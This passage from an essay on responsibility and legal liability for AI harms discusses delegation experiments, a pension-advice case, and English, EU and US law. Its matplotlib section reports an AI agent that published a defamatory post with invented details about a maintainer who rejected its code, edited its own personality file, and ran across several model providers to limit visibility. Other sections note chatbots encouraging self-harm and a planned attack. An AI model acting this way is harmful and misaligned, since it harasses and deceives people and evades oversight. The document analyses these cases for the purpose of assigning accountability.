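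A vague instruction is a poor excuse for someone who knows what it will produce. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common predictions were right. So people who chose the dishonest examples probably understood what they were choosing. They are like a manager who tells his sales staff to hit the target and adds that he doesn't want to know how. Even without the details, he knows enough about what they will do to be blamed for it.

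The adviser's instruction was vague for a different reason. She didn't want the AI agent to ignore the exit charge and had nothing to gain if it did, so we could accuse her of carelessness at most. But she could have given the same instruction, "file the better transfer", while hoping for a transfer that paid her a higher commission. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what she expected the AI agent to do.

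One hypothesis is that acting through a proxy gives people a "moral shield", so that they feel less responsible for harm they didn't do directly. The experiments with the die fit this idea but don't establish it. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Constantinescu describes a study that points the other way, in which people operating a humanoid robot felt guilty and wanted to apologise after it insulted someone in their voice, although they hadn't caused the insult. Even if the shield exists, feeling less responsible wouldn't show that people are less responsible.

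### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free graph-drawing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

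Shambaugh had closed the request because matplotlib required that a human understand any new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. Shambaugh adds that the maintainers later decided against the change on technical grounds, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

The AI agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a social experiment. According to the account Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule and blog about its work. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported comments on its work,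 the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

A file describing the AI agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down or let anyone intimidate it. The file also told it not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and said everything else was "fair game". The AI agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

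Judged by the four parts of an agenda, this one had a purpose but almost no limits. Its considerations encouraged the AI agent to fight back, and instead of setting an escalation trigger, the operator told it not to ask. That is a failure of specification. Letting the AI agent rewrite its own personality doesn't excuse the operator, who could have prevented this or checked the file. There was also a failure of inspection, because after hearing about the angry reaction, the operator told the AI agent only to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. We might also ask the companies behind the models about compliance, since the attack seems to break the file's one rule about behaviour.

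All this assumes that the operator's account is true. Shambaugh puts the chance that the AI agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a person was pretending to be an AI agent at 5%. These are his personal estimates, and he had only public records of the agent's activity. If the operator ordered or approved the attack, they used an AI agent to harass someone, which is worse than failing to supervise it. But even if the agent acted without direction, the operator seems blameworthy, because anyone could have foreseen that an AI agent with these instructions might treat somebody badly after a rejection, even though nobody could have predicted this particular post.

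The project's rules were easier to apply to the code than to the person behind it. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* holds contributors responsible for what they produce with AI, and forbids bots and AI agents from opening requests or posting comments themselves. NumPy's *AI Policy* similarly bars AI agents from submitting code on their own. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the rules of six open-source organisations and found that only matplotlib and LLVM, a project that builds programming tools, explicitly covered AI agents acting alone. The same AI agent also submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics library whose policy assumed that a human would operate the tool and take responsibility. One contributor proposed extending the policy to AI agents, but this was still undecided in May 2026.

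Matplotlib could reject the code and ban the account, but neither would have made anyone explain the attack to Shambaugh. For several days he didn't know whom to ask. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology he eventually received, which began, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". The operator had owed him an answer, but Shambaugh got one only because the operator chose to give it.

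## How the law divides liability

The operator of MJ Rathbun could choose whether to answer Shambaugh, but a defendant who loses in court has to pay. To get his £12,000 back, the client needs to find someone who is liable, and this may not be the person he blames most.

Lawyers can classify the model in several ways. If it was the adviser's tool, what she did with it was her own conduct. If it was more like a colleague advising her, the question is whether she should have relied on it. If it communicates on a firm's behalf, it is a kind of representative, and the firm may be held to what it tells people. If it is a product, its maker may be liable for its defects.

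English law would govern the pension case if the firm and client were in England. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how that law applies to unintended harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by a senior judge, published this statement in July 2026. It doesn't bind the courts, but few AI cases have reached them, so lawyers are likely to rely on it. Whittaker (2026) summarises the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Whittaker served on the expert group that supported its drafters.

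### The professional who signs

Courts have dealt most often with lawyers who cite cases that don't exist. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two such lawsuits together. In one, a barrister had cited five invented cases. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They said lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research, just as they must check a trainee's work or internet search results.

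A lawyer has the same duty to check a trainee's work as a search engine's results, so the judges didn't need to decide whether the AI was more like a junior colleague or a tool. A month later, in *Johnson v Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over invented citations, although only one of them had used ChatGPT.

These judgments were about lawyers' duties to the court, not about compensating clients. But financial advisers also have to use reasonable skill and care, and courts judge this by what competent members of the profession ordinarily do. According to Whittaker, a professional may be negligent if she uses an unsuitable model, doesn't check it properly before using it or doesn't test its output effectively. She may even be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

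The adviser who pasted in the answer unread seems to have fallen below this standard. But the client must also show that her carelessness caused his loss, usually by showing that he would have kept the money if she had been careful. Reading the answer might not have alerted her to the charge, so he would do better to rely on her failure to phone the old provider. He could make the same argument against the adviser who questioned the model for forty turns, and her effort wouldn't reduce what he could claim.

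### The firm behind the chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The correct rule was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

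This was a small claims decision that other courts needn't follow, but the taskforce reached a similar view of English law. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that businesses can't avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information. Whittaker explains that a person or company will generally be liable for a negligent misstatement if they presented the chatbot as communicating on their behalf.

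If the client had asked a chatbot on the firm's website about his transfer, he could have used this rule against the firm. In the pension case, the model communicated only with the adviser, who then advised the client. But if the adviser was negligent, the client could still claim from the firm under vicarious liability, which normally makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

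The firm isn't vicariously liable for the model, because the model isn't a legal person and can't commit a wrong. If a well-trained, well-supervised junior employee carelessly leaves out the exit charge, the firm is liable for his mistake. If an AI agent leaves it out, the client has to show that a person was careless or that the firm broke a duty of its own, for instance under its contract with the client. A client could therefore be worse off because the firm replaced a person with software. Some duties prevent this. For example, an NHS trust can't escape its duty to patients by blaming a defect on the company that developed its AI tool.

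### The developer as producer

Product liability is strict, so an injured person has to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has announced that it will review the Act, including its treatment of software. Reform might not help the client, however, because the Act covers injury and damage to property but not money lost by following bad advice.

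The client could instead claim that the developer was negligent. Whittaker reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but that the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. So a company that sells a model for comparing pensions is at more risk than one whose general chatbot happens to compare them. Even then, English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the person who lost the money, and this developer had never dealt with the client.

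The European Union updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that faulty updates and missing security updates can make a manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software. This suits language models, since their developers can change them after people have come to rely on them. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Austria was late, with no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

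A client in Vienna who lost the same money still couldn't recover it under the directive, even though the directive treats software as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for lost money. It adds that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to prove that someone's fault had led to harm from an AI system. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. One Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. A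 centre-right member replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for companies on preventing harm, and doesn't give people like the client a right to compensation when prevention fails.

In the United States, families have sued developers under product liability law over chatbots' influence on users' decisions. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not decide whether the design had caused his death. In August 2025 another family made similar claims in *Raine v OpenAI* over the death of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI denied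 causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT.

The judge's distinction between design and ideas would be hard to apply to the exit charge. If the developer trained the model to prefer short comparisons and this made it leave out fees, the omission looks like a design defect. If the model usually lists fees but missed this one, the omission looks more like a mistake in a single piece of advice.

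An English criminal court also considered a chatbot's influence in *R v Chail* (2023), which Krook discusses in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). Chail, who was mentally ill, told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and assured him that he could carry it out. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he acted, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook argues that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The court treated the chatbot as an influence on Chail's thinking, much as one would under the embedded view, and punished only Chail.

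### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The adviser's AI agent acts for her, but it is not her agent under the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, such as estate agents. A legal agent has to be a person who agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay for breaking that duty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody expected.

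This deprives the adviser of an excuse, because a principal can sometimes disown a deal that a human agent made without authority, but it is harder to disown what one's own tool did. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, mention a similar rule in a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which makes the user of a system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The old pension provider knew about its own exit charge but had no reason to think that the AI agent had overlooked it, so it could probably keep the money.

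A legal system can also limit what people owe for the acts of those it doesn't recognise as persons. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law dealt with business conducted by slaves. If a master had ordered a transaction, creditors could claim the full amount from him. If the slave had made it while managing a fund, they could claim only up to the value of the fund. A similar limit for AI agents might be fair to companies that knowingly trade with them, but it would be less fair to the client, who didn't know that an AI agent was handling his savings.

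### Autonomy as a defence

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they didn't cause it or that someone else shared the fault. Under this law, the adviser couldn't escape liability by arguing that the AI agent chose the transfer, but she could argue that no competent adviser would have expected it to miss the charge.

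The English taskforce goes further. In its view, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer, a deployer or both would very probably be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on what the system can do and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Missing a fee is a foreseeable mistake, so the firm that let the AI agent file transfers overnight would have trouble arguing that the loss was unforeseeable.

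Regulators have rejected autonomy as an excuse too. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. In the UK, financial firms must achieve certain outcomes for customers, and senior managers are personally responsible too. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), seemed unlikely to accept autonomy as a defence, though a review it published in 2026 left the matter to future reform.

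These duties are less absolute than they sound. Regulators are often lenient towards firms that follow official guidance, and they find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Reed and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a firm has to do more than take reasonable care but doesn't have to guarantee the result. When a model only gives advice and a person makes the decision, they think the firm has the same responsibility as it would without AI. If its advisers start approving whatever the model suggests, the firm is expected to deal with this through training and better procedures.

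Mukherjee and Chang worry that an AI system's autonomy could shield the people behind it from liability by making it hard to tell what they intended or could foresee. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user only asked for a report, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Under their proposal, which they call "operational agency", courts would treat the system's behavior as evidence about the people who built and used it. Courts would look at what goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and then trace how each person's choices contributed to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang don't want the AI system to become a legal person.

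In the delegated version, the records might show that the AI agent compared only annual fees and then reported "lowest fees selected". That would be evidence against the developer if its design had hidden the omission. The adviser's failure to step in wouldn't excuse the developer, since she could hardly correct a problem that the system hid from her. The proposal seems most useful for cases like this one, but it needs records detailed enough to show what the system did.

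Proposals in the United States would change liability in different ways. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and void contracts that shift the cost to someone else. The group argues that this would encourage developers to make models safe before releasing them.

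By contrast, the RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that doctors and lawyers would remain liable to their clients for AI work they hadn't checked. If the bill treated financial advisers the same way, it could make them moral crumple zones by statute. The protection wouldn't apply to non-professional use, so a client who consulted the chatbot on his own might have a better claim against the developer than one who paid for advice.

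### The three versions in court

Under English law as it stood in late 2026, the client's claims might look like this.

| | Worked through | Accepted | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the adviser negligent? | Yes, if a competent adviser would have asked the old provider about charges | Yes, but the client must show that proper checks would have revealed the charge | Probably, if a competent adviser wouldn't have let the AI agent file without review |
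| Is the firm liable? | Yes, if she was negligent or the firm broke its contract | The same | The same, and perhaps for giving the AI agent permission to file |
| Is the developer liable to the client? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Somewhat more likely, but the loss is still purely financial |

In all three versions, the client's best claim is against the firm, which hired the adviser, chose the model and agreed to look after the client's pension. The firm could then try to recover some of the money from the developer, but their contract might limit what the developer owes.

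A court can also reduce compensation when the person claiming it was partly at fault. The taskforce's examples, which Pinsent Masons quotes, include a user who ignores a system's warnings or fails to intervene when errors first appear. The firm could therefore recover less from the developer if the adviser had ignored earlier mistakes. The client's compensation would rarely be reduced, but it could be if, for example, he had received a letter about the exit charge and told no one.

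### Where liability and blame part

The way courts divide compensation fits the view that blame isn't a fixed amount, since two parties can each be fully liable for the same loss. If the firm and the developer were both liable for the client's loss, English law would usually let him claim the full £12,000 from either, though he couldn't collect it twice. Whichever one paid could then ask a court to make the other contribute a fair share.

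Liability can also fall on someone who deserves little blame. Reed and colleagues point out that regulators place most of the burden on the user, even when a supplier caused the failure or when nobody is fully morally responsible (the problem of many hands). They would keep the user primarily responsible but extend regulation to the user's suppliers. Microsoft helped fund their research, although this proposal could put new duties on companies like Microsoft.

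The firm can buy insurance, spread the cost across its customers and negotiate with the developer, while the client can do none of these things. We could defend making the firm pay on these grounds, but they don't justify resenting the firm.

The law sometimes rewards conduct we would blame. Reed and colleagues warn that a firm that monitors its AI system closely produces evidence that it knew about a problem, while a firm that barely monitors its system can plead ignorance. Morally, a firm that avoids finding out about problems seems worse than one that monitors its system but is slow to act. A settlement can also end a lawsuit without anyone giving the explanation that strict moral answerability requires.

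None of the court decisions above relied on an extended-mind argument, and neither Whittaker nor Reed and colleagues mention one that did. The US Supreme Court came close to the language of the thesis in *Riley v California* (2014), when it said that a visitor from Mars might take phones for part of the human body. But that case concerned police searches, and the Court protected phones mainly because they hold so much private information.

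The argument would make little difference to a negligence claim. A court would hold the adviser to the standard of a competent professional whether she forgot the charge or the model left it out. The argument could matter much more in criminal law, where many offences require intent. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. He argues that nobody would be guilty under a traditional analysis, because the user and developer didn't intend the crime and the AI agent can't have a guilty mind.

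If the AI agent were part of the user's mind, a prosecutor might argue that the agent's plan for a pyramid scheme was the user's own intention. The user could then be guilty of planning something he had never thought of and would have refused to do. Krook instead proposes holding users liable for recklessness, or strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. A court could then convict a user for ignoring an obvious danger, without having to treat the scheme as his idea.
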